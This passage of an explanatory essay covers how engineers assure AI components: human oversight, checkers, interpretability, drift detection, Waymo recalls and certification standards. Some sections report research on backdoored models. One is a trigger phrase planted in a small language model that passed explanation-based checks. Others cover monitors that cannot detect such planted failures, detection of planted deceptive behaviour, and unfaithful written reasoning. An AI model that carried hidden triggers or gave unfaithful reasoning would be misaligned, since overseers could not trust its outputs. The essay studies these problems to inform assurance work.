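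The pedestrian wasn't hard to see. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer in the same car could see a person beside the road from 637 feet away. At the speed of the collision, that distance would have given the operator nearly ten seconds to react. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for, so a normal driver might have noticed the pedestrian later, but still in time to brake.

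One operator's behaviour can't show how often people miss errors, but the circumstances made it easy to stop paying attention. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely, which psychologists call automation bias. A more reliable component may make this worse, because supervisors see fewer errors and have less reason to stay alert.

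Attentive people make mistakes too. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. Several instruments correctly showed that the left engine was faulty. The pilots shut down the right engine because they knew the cabin's ventilation was connected to it in older versions of the aircraft, but in this version it was connected to the left. The damaged engine later failed, the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, and 47 people died.

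Dreyfuss and Raux found that people are also poor at guessing which of an AI's answers are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the answers that look suspicious will therefore miss many errors.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower the imperfect-guard bound, because no person is perfect. Engineers have to measure what fraction of the component's errors reviewers miss. One way is to mix known errors into the normal work without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers miss 30 of 100, and the component is wrong once in 1,000 times, about three errors in 10,000 outputs will get through. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Uber had no comparable measurement. Its managers examined some of the video of operators but couldn't document how often.

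### Outputs that are cheap to check

Guards work best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. For a problem like this, it doesn't matter how the answer was produced.

Sha shows how to build a dependable system around such a check. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They run the fast program first, with a time limit, and compare each item in its output with the next to check that they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, they use the slow program. The system always produces a correct result and is usually fast.

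Checking the order isn't enough, because an empty list or a list of identical numbers would pass. Sha's design prevents this by letting the fast program rearrange the original items but not add, change or delete any.

With a sound and complete checker, an unreliable generator wastes time but can't cause a wrong answer. If a model produces a valid answer on one attempt in 100, and attempts are independent, it needs 100 attempts on average. But a flaw in the checker becomes more dangerous as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Littlewood and Rushby's pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect checker fails whenever the system it guards does, may then be close to the truth.

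Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this approach for plans, schedules, software and engineering designs, wherever a reliable analysis tool exists. It can also apply to some decisions. If a model rejects a loan and outputs the explanation that $5,000 more income would have led to approval, a conventional program can check that explanation against the lender's policy. The approach fails when a design is too unusual for the tool, as a lopsided aircraft might be for an aerodynamic simulator, or when no reliable tool exists, as with strategies for handling real-world events.

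### Lean and the meaning of a proof

Mathematics suits this approach especially well. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Some of the AI-generated mathematics of 2026 came with proofs checked in Lean. Nobody has to trust or understand the model that wrote such a proof. The formal statement is proved if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof uses no unapproved axioms or placeholders for missing steps.

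The reader still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if someone states the theorem using them and forgets to exclude zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. An AI system could correctly disprove that statement without contradicting Fermat's theorem.

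Other mistakes make a false claim look proved. If a statement's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows. Definitions can also mislead. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because the answer has to be a natural number, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. A mathematician can read the statement and the definitions it uses, test them on known cases, and prove a few simple consequences that should hold. This still takes human judgement and is harder when the statement depends on many new definitions.

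Software has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a process in which a language model translates a written requirement into formal logic, a verification tool reports errors, and the model revises its translation until the tool finds none. The tool can show that the translation is consistent or has certain properties, but it can't compare it with what the customer meant.

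## Whether a component must be understood to be relied on

A reliable checker lets engineers use a component that nobody understands, but many critical tasks have no such checker. For those tasks, safety engineers have a long-standing argument that a component's designers must understand how it works. The version that Bloomfield and Rushby give for AI has five steps:

1. Some uses are so dangerous that failures must be extremely rare.
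2. Testing can't show that failures are that rare.
3. Only an understanding of the design can supply the missing confidence.
4. Nobody understands learned models well enough for this.
5. A learned model therefore shouldn't carry such a function alone.

The last word allows for guards, which can make a system safer than the model inside it. There are serious objections to the earlier steps.

### Which uses the argument covers

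The argument applies only where the permitted failure rate is too low to test. Bloomfield and Rushby call their allocations of risk speculative, because the right figure depends on how many copies of a system are running, how people use them and how bad the harm is. They suggest a failure rate of perhaps one in a trillion for an AI whose failure could threaten humanity, which is a thousand times stricter than aviation's figure. A model that sorts X-rays for a radiologist might need a rate of only one in 1,000, which a hospital can test with a few thousand scans.

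One objection to very strict safety targets is that they can lead to more deaths. A driverless car that halved the death rate would be worth having, even though it would fall far short of aviation's standard. This is a good reason to relax the target, but testing would still be hard, because showing that a car is even as safe as human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

Another objection is that large fleets eventually drive those miles, and Waymo's record supports strong claims about injuries. But that evidence becomes available only after the public has borne the risk, so the claim about testing still holds for what engineers can show before deployment.

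### Whether understanding fills the gap

Bloomfield and Rushby say that as the stakes rise, analysis of the program should supply more of the evidence and testing less. To show that this works, they cite the safety record of commercial aircraft, which is itself evidence from outcomes. That record concerns a method of building aircraft rather than one component, but it still means that trust in understanding rests partly on a track record. A method of building learned models could in principle gain a similar record, though that would take many systems and many years.

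Understanding a system's parts doesn't prevent every disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby list Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among accidents caused wholly or partly by unexpected interactions between components that were working as specified. Understanding is also not always necessary, because a verifier can prove a property of a network whose parameters nobody can interpret, though such proofs are so far a narrow exception.

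Doctors have often relied on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before learning its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most had a theory behind them.

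Some ethicists conclude that where causes are only partly understood, careful trials are a better guide than explanations. On this view, regulators should approve a model for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. A general preference for simple models could kill patients if those models are less accurate and so miss more disease. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge of "lethal prejudice".

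The case from medicine is persuasive about average benefit, but drug trials don't establish very low failure rates. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial supports only an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its rate. Doctors can often accept that limit because their patients are already ill and they can stop the treatment. The medical case and the engineers' argument therefore conflict less than they seem to. Trials can justify using an opaque model where one failure in 1,000 is tolerable, and the engineers' argument concerns uses that need a lower failure rate.

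### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that people should understand the models behind such decisions, but denies that learned models have to be opaque. An algorithm can search for a model that is both accurate and short by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 percent of cases. An algorithm of this kind produced three rules from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

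These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that is widely used in US courts and needs more than 130 inputs. Having so many inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If people mistype 1 percent of the inputs, 73 percent of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is a better example. On a fixed set of data, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, but interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly.

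Rudin's claim that interpretable models needn't be less accurate is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of offences. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin also proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would affect courts and lenders long before it affected pedestrian detectors in cars.

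A readable model can still be wrong. Anyone can work out what the three rules predict about a person, but reading the rules doesn't show whether that person will be arrested. Aircraft engineers can infer reliability from a design because they can check it against a specification and well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable specification or theory for who will be arrested or what a pedestrian looks like.

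Readability gives engineers a way to find particular faults. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined models that predicted deaths from pneumonia, and found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use the prediction to decide who needed that care. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

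### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

A more common approach is to keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler model that imitates it in order to explain it. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original could replace it. If the two models agree on 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 percent, and users don't know which cases those are.

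An imitation of a model can match all of its predictions and still misrepresent how it makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that used race could reproduce many of those predictions, and anyone who relied on it to explain the original model would wrongly conclude that the original used race too.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working knowledge of a system and make doctors and AI more accurate together. This is compatible with Rudin's point, because an explanation that is right about typical cases may help a doctor but can't support a limit on rare failures, which are likely to be among the cases it gets wrong.

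*Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) takes the more extreme view that every attempt to explain a deep network must fail. Landgrebe defines an explanation as an exact or nearly exact causal account of how an input leads to an output. Maxwell's equations give such an account of electromagnetic fields with a handful of variables. A network has millions or billions of interacting terms, and people can follow only a few. Landgrebe calls researchers' accounts of networks "interpretations", which give users a subjective sense of meaning, as a sermon does for a biblical text, but don't work reliably from one input to the next.

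A system with many terms may still have a simple description, as the radioactive decay of a trillion atoms does. But the decay law describes the total number of decays, not the behavior of each atom, and Landgrebe is right that nobody has a comparably simple account of a large network's individual outputs.

Landgrebe would still use networks, and compares them to jet aircraft. Engineers can't model lift exactly, but they specify the conditions in which a plane may fly and test it under those conditions. Such tests reveal more about planes than about networks. Lift mostly changes gradually with speed and angle, and engineers know where it drops suddenly, so a test at one speed helps predict lift at similar speeds. A network, however, may change its answer after a change to the image that nobody can see.

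Landgrebe's other proposal is to make the last step of the system deterministic. In one example, an electricity company's chatbot translates a customer's message into a logical formula, a theorem prover matches the formula to a known request, and fixed rules carry it out. Messages that match nothing go to a person. Landgrebe says that engineers can test and certify such a system as long as the translations are correct. Most of the difficulty is in getting the translations right, because if the chatbot misreads a complaint as a cancellation, the rules will cancel the contract.

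### What interpretability research can foresee

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand how networks work internally by looking for features and circuits. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and circuits are groups of parts that together perform a step of the computation. For a safety engineer, the important test of this research is whether it can predict how a network will behave on new inputs.

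To test this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

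| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Yes |
|) | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
|)( | Valid | Invalid | No |

All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on strings like those in training, so ordinary test scores couldn't show which rule a model had learned. The researchers then looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a transformer's input influences a calculation. In some models, attention on familiar strings tracked the places where brackets closed too early. Those models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on strings like the last one in the table.

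The attention patterns predicted whether models would follow the nesting rule, but they did not reliably explain why. When the researchers disabled the patterns, some models followed the rule less well and others followed it better, so in the second group the patterns had been hindering the behavior they predicted. Disabling them had large effects on unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6 percentage points on average. An engineer who tested the mechanism only on familiar data would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

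A few models used only the first bracket on unfamiliar strings. They can't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers.

The study used hundreds of tiny models and two rules that the researchers knew in advance, whereas a designer normally has one large model and no list of the rules it might have learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) states that detecting such failures to generalise remains a significant challenge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. An agent's mistake may build up from causes spread across many steps.

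In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the whole field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". There have been successes, such as when MacDiarmid and colleagues used a model's internal activity to detect a planted deceptive behaviour that standard tests missed.

A partial analysis can create false confidence. If researchers examine 30 percent of a network's computation and find no circuit for deception, one may still exist in the other 70 percent. Even a thorough analysis can be incomplete. In 2023 one group explained how small networks, among the simplest that researchers study, had learned a type of abstract algebra. In 2024 a second group argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete.

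Current interpretability methods can reveal some faults in large networks but can't show that none remain. The fourth step of the engineers' argument therefore holds for these networks, given present methods. It doesn't imply Landgrebe's stronger claim that understanding them is impossible.

### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easier way to understand them. If the text showed how the model reached its answer, a reviewer could read it and reject unsound steps.

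Unlike an explanation added afterwards, a model's written reasoning affects its answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. But the model may already be likely to give a particular answer before it starts writing, and may then produce an argument for that answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer.

One way to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. If a model recommends a different treatment when only the patient's postcode changes, but its reasoning mentions only symptoms both times, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Another way is to alter a step in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same however the step is changed, the model probably didn't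 depend on that step. Barez and colleagues also suggest comparing the written reasoning with the model's internal activity.

*Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Reading that reasoning can still be useful, because a visible mistake or a stated plan to break a rule is worth acting on. But a sound written argument doesn't prove that the model used it, so an engineer who wants to rely on the text needs to know how often it is unfaithful in the cases that matter.

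### What prediction tests can't detect

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, claim to prove that no monitor based on predictions alone can detect a certain class of failure. Their proof is short. Let P be the distribution of the data that engineers use to certify a model, and let v be a feature that is always zero in those data. Take a reliable model with score s(x), and a compromised one with score

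s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

where W is a large number. Since v is zero throughout the certification data, the two models give identical outputs there. Any measure calculated from the inputs, the true answers and those outputs must also be identical, including accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. Once v is no longer zero, the models can behave very differently.

For example, an X-ray classifier learned to use the word "portable", which some machines print on the image. If a hospital tests two models only on images without that word, it can't tell whether one of them depends on it. If one does, the difference appears when the hospital starts using portable machines.

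The class therefore consists of failures that depend on a feature absent from the certification data. (A second theorem extends the result, approximately, to features that barely vary in that data.) The theorem doesn't cover monitors that check inputs during use, since those could detect the new word, or methods that examine the model's parameters or internal activity.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting these failures before deployment requires access to the model's structure. This is too strong, because a tester could add the word "portable" to an old X-ray, run both models and see the difference without reading any parameters. The theorem limits what engineers can learn from ordinary data, but they can learn more by choosing their own inputs. Access to the model's internals may still be valuable, since nobody can try every mark or phrase.

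The paper's experiments show how hard it is to use that access. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare cue in the training data. At the heaviest dose, adding the cue to other messages made the classifier misclassify them 88 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. Coverage stayed at its 90 percent target, and accuracy on a validation set with the same planted cue rose from 73 to 89 percent. The measure of change in the model's explanations increased with the attack from 0.10 to 0.18, but the researchers had set its limit at 0.20, so the compromised classifier would have passed.

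The researchers then planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a fifth of one class's training messages contained the phrase, the attack worked 99 percent of the time. Coverage on clean messages again didn't reveal the attack, and this time neither did the explanations, because the researchers computed them on messages without the phrase. Explaining a model's behaviour on familiar inputs may reveal no more about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones than testing it on familiar inputs does.

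### Hurricane forecasts

Experts can have good reason to rely on a model whose workings they can't interpret. For example, the US National Hurricane Center began working with an AI model from Google DeepMind in 2025, and the model's forecasts of storm paths were very accurate that season.

Several features of the task make this trust reasonable, and emergency braking has few of them:

- Every forecast gets a score within days. A braking system may run for years without meeting the situation in which it would fail.
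- The score is a distance, so a forecast that misses by 50 miles is informative even if nobody is hurt. A count of crashes gives almost no information until there is one.
- The forecast doesn't alter the storm, whereas braking changes what happens next and can hide whether it was necessary.
- Forecasters have other models to compare and time to think before they issue the official forecast. A car has a second or two.
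- A lower average error is valuable in itself, while a braking system also has to avoid rare disasters.

Engineers can borrow the second feature by measuring how close each car comes to a collision. They also need separate evidence that near misses predict crashes, because a car whose detector never recognises people in mascot costumes may record no near misses before it hits someone wearing one.

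Even in hurricane forecasting, a season's scores are good evidence of how well a model usually performs but weak evidence of how it will handle a storm unlike any in its training data. They also can't rule out rare gross errors. Suppose a model makes 400 forecasts in a season without one. If the forecasts were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about one in 133 on the rate of gross errors. Successive forecasts of the same storm aren't independent, so the actual limit is higher.

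## When evidence expires, and what certifiers accept

A season of hurricane forecast scores is evidence about only one version of a model and one year's storms. Test results for any learned component are limited in the same way. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability is valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, and that it expires when the model, its data or its tools change.

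A component's failure rate in use can change for three separate reasons.

A component's error rate can change when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 5 percent at night. If night images rise from 10 to 30 percent of the total, its overall miss rate rises from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, even though neither the detector nor the pedestrians have changed.

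The right answers may change while the inputs look the same. A model that predicts deaths from pneumonia will overestimate the risk once a better drug arrives, because patients with the same blood test results will survive more often than before.

The component itself may change. Retraining a network or editing a prompt makes a new component, and strictly speaking, so does switching to a chip that rounds differently. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants an impact analysis after any change to the hardware or software that runs a model, so the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically.

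### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, used records from three health systems to build a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. The company reported a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

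In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported the model's performance on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Its discrimination was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

Some of that gap probably comes from how each team decided who had sepsis. Epic's developers had relied partly on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. But a hospital that had planned its staffing around Epic's figures would have been wrong either way. In a later comparison of nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or other serious illnesses.

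The inputs also changed. In April 2020, Michigan turned off the alerts because the first wave of COVID-19 patients triggered so many spurious ones.

Epic issued a revised version in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That solves part of the problem, but each hospital then has a different component, which needs its own test. In 2024 another Michigan team found a deeper weakness in the original model. It ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. The performance of such a model will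 change whenever doctors change their habits, even if the patients and the software stay the same.

### Detecting drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. The usual detector compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

SafeML is one family of such detectors. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, used it in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML decides whether to trust the reading:

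1. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the new image and the training images, separately for red, green and blue. For two equally large sets of numbers, this distance is the average gap after sorting both. If the training values are 100, 120 and 140 and the new ones are 60, 80 and 100, the distance is 40.
2. It draws many random samples and computes the share that lie at least as far from the training data as the new image does. This share is the p-value.
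3. If the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or lower, it marks the reading as unreliable.

SafeML's output goes into a Bayesian network, a probability model that also uses speed, distance and sensor quality. When SafeML rejects a reading, the vehicle falls back to a simpler cruise-control mode.

Three tests, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, will together flag up to 3 percent of ordinary signs, or up to about three an hour for a vehicle that passes 100 signs an hour. A test on colour values can also miss a change that matters. For example, a few strips of black tape might turn a 30 into an 80 while hardly altering the colours.

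The larger limitation is that this kind of detector looks only at inputs. To find out whether the right answers have changed, engineers need recent labelled cases, and many of them if failures are rare. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 90 percent chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled. They would need about 1,200 labelled cases to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent, and about 120,000 to detect a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

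### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, gives Waymo's explanation. The cars' software had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no trouble of this kind until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo car as blocking the school bus and moved the car out of the way.

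| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the software in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |

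Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It owns every car, so it was able to apply the repair in less than two weeks once the repair was ready.

NHTSA's *Investigation* of the bus incidents notes that Waymo's system had exceeded 100 million miles of driving in July 2025. Those miles came before the August release, so they couldn't test that release's predictions. A drift detector on the cameras would probably have found nothing, since the buses' appearance hadn't changed. Waymo noticed the problem because it was counting how often its cars passed buses.

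The update didn't end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but on this account the car waited as it should have until a person gave it wrong information, which the November update could not have corrected.

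In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. It adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

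The fix may have lowered the incident rate considerably, even though most of the incidents came after it. Schools were open for roughly nine weeks between the wide rollout of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and for roughly 40 weeks between the repair and the query. If the rate hadn't changed, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the repair. Still, the incidents after the repair show that it didn't make the cars reliable around school buses.

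### Claims, indicators and exposure

The update removed one cause of a hazard that had others. An assurance case helps here if it starts from the hazard and records, for each claim, what would make its evidence out of date. Part of a case for school buses might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Retest after a change in |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped bus with active signals | Labelled recordings | Cameras, perception model, bus designs |
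| The planning software keeps the car still | Simulated and replayed encounters | Any prediction or planning software |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | Test questions mixed into normal work | Staff, training, the wording of the question |

The August release broke the second claim, and the January incident was a failure of the third.

A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a claim, with a limit that follows from the claim. If the measurement passes the limit, engineers have reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose the claim is that cars pass a stopped school bus in at most one of 10,000 encounters, and the fleet has 1,000 encounters each school day. The claim then allows an average of at most one violation every ten school days. If violations are independent and occur at exactly the permitted rate, the chance of four or more in that period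 is 1.9 percent, so four is a sensible alarm level. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the alarm would go off within ten school days with 99 percent probability. A school year has about 18 such periods, so a fleet exactly at the limit would have a 29 percent chance of at least one false alarm per year.

This only works if someone counts the encounters. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week, a rate of a little less than one citation per million miles. But most miles contain no school bus, and the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. If a car meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, the cars drew a citation in about one encounter in 120, but if it meets one every 1,000 miles, the figure is about one in 1,200. Citations also undercount violations because they depend on a camera or a police officer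 being there.

Compulsory incident reports have a similar gap. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but it doesn't cover a vehicle passing a bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA's *Investigation* of a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car struck a child and caused minor injuries, records that the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. Pan and colleagues would use incident reports that lack exposure figures only to classify causes. They want registries for AI systems to publish how many systems are in use and for how many hours or tool calls.

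### Retesting after an update

Pan and colleagues ask engineers to record every change to a prompt, model, tool or policy and retest the parts it affects. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on a changed line, but retraining a network can alter its output on any input, so it may affect every part.

Comparing versions can save much of the work. If engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs, then

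P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(outputs differ)

because the new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ. If the two agree on three million inputs drawn from the operational profile, the rule of three limits the last term to one in a million, with 95 percent confidence. Nobody has to know the right answers. A worthwhile update will change some outputs, of course, but people then need to label only the cases where the versions disagree.

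Replaying recordings is less reliable for a component whose actions affect what happens next. If the new version would have braked earlier, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. Suppose a developer retrains a model 20 times, no version is good enough, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A test report should therefore include the versions that failed, and the final candidate should be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it.

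Changing the conditions of use is sometimes safer than changing the component. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo began using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This interim remedy needed no new driving software, so the evidence for ordinary roads in ordinary weather remained as good as before. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, which shows that a weakness can stay hidden for years if the situation that exposes it is rare.

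Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones needed both kinds of remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove into a closed zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, five more on 19 April, and seven near San Francisco on 18 May. Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days, as one would expect when every car runs the same software and meets the same roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events, lifted the restriction once it had made some operational changes, and reimposed it in May. It began installing new software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. Nine days of driving could not show that such a sporadic error was gone, so the confidence to resume would have had to come from simulation, staged tests and an understanding of the cause.

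### What certifiers ask for

A regulator must decide what evidence is enough before a component enters service, and whether the approval still holds after the next update. Most of the documents on learned components are new, and several are unfinished.

EASA's detailed material is still at the proposal stage. EASA (2026) lists draft specifications from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance from June 2026. The core of its approach is "learning assurance", which requires developers to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the data represent the intended use, and that the model performs well on independent data, with a numerical bound on how well that performance generalises. EASA also wants explanations suited to the people who use or inspect the system, and monitoring for drift and incidents. It expects additional safeguards where nobody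 can fully explain a model's logic.

Aviation grades each part of a system from A to E by the worst effect of its failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A (catastrophic) and B (hazardous). EASA will accept only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples.

The FAA works case by case. An applicant proposes a project, and the applicant and the agency agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence will be enough. The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and its first approvals are for learned AI.

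Industry is meanwhile writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A supporting document on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is due in June 2027.

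Other fields have their own documents:

- ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements the older car-safety standards.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It did much to popularise safety performance indicators.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, is a technical report on AI in safety functions of all kinds. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first, extra methods can make up the shortfall in the second, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. A report of this type contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that does.
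- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024. The maker of a medical device describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.
- Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. EU lawmakers have postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

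| Document | What it mainly asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposals | Process, explanation, monitoring, and guards where explanation falls short | At first, levels A and B and models that learn in service |
| FAA issue papers | Process and test results, agreed for each project | At first, models that learn in service |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Process | Reinforcement learning, which has its own document |
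| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process, an assurance argument, monitoring | Everything except production road vehicles; also mopeds |
| UL 4600 | An assurance case, independent assessment, monitoring | Vehicles that need a human driver to supervise |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing binding; it describes processes and guards | Technology in its third class |
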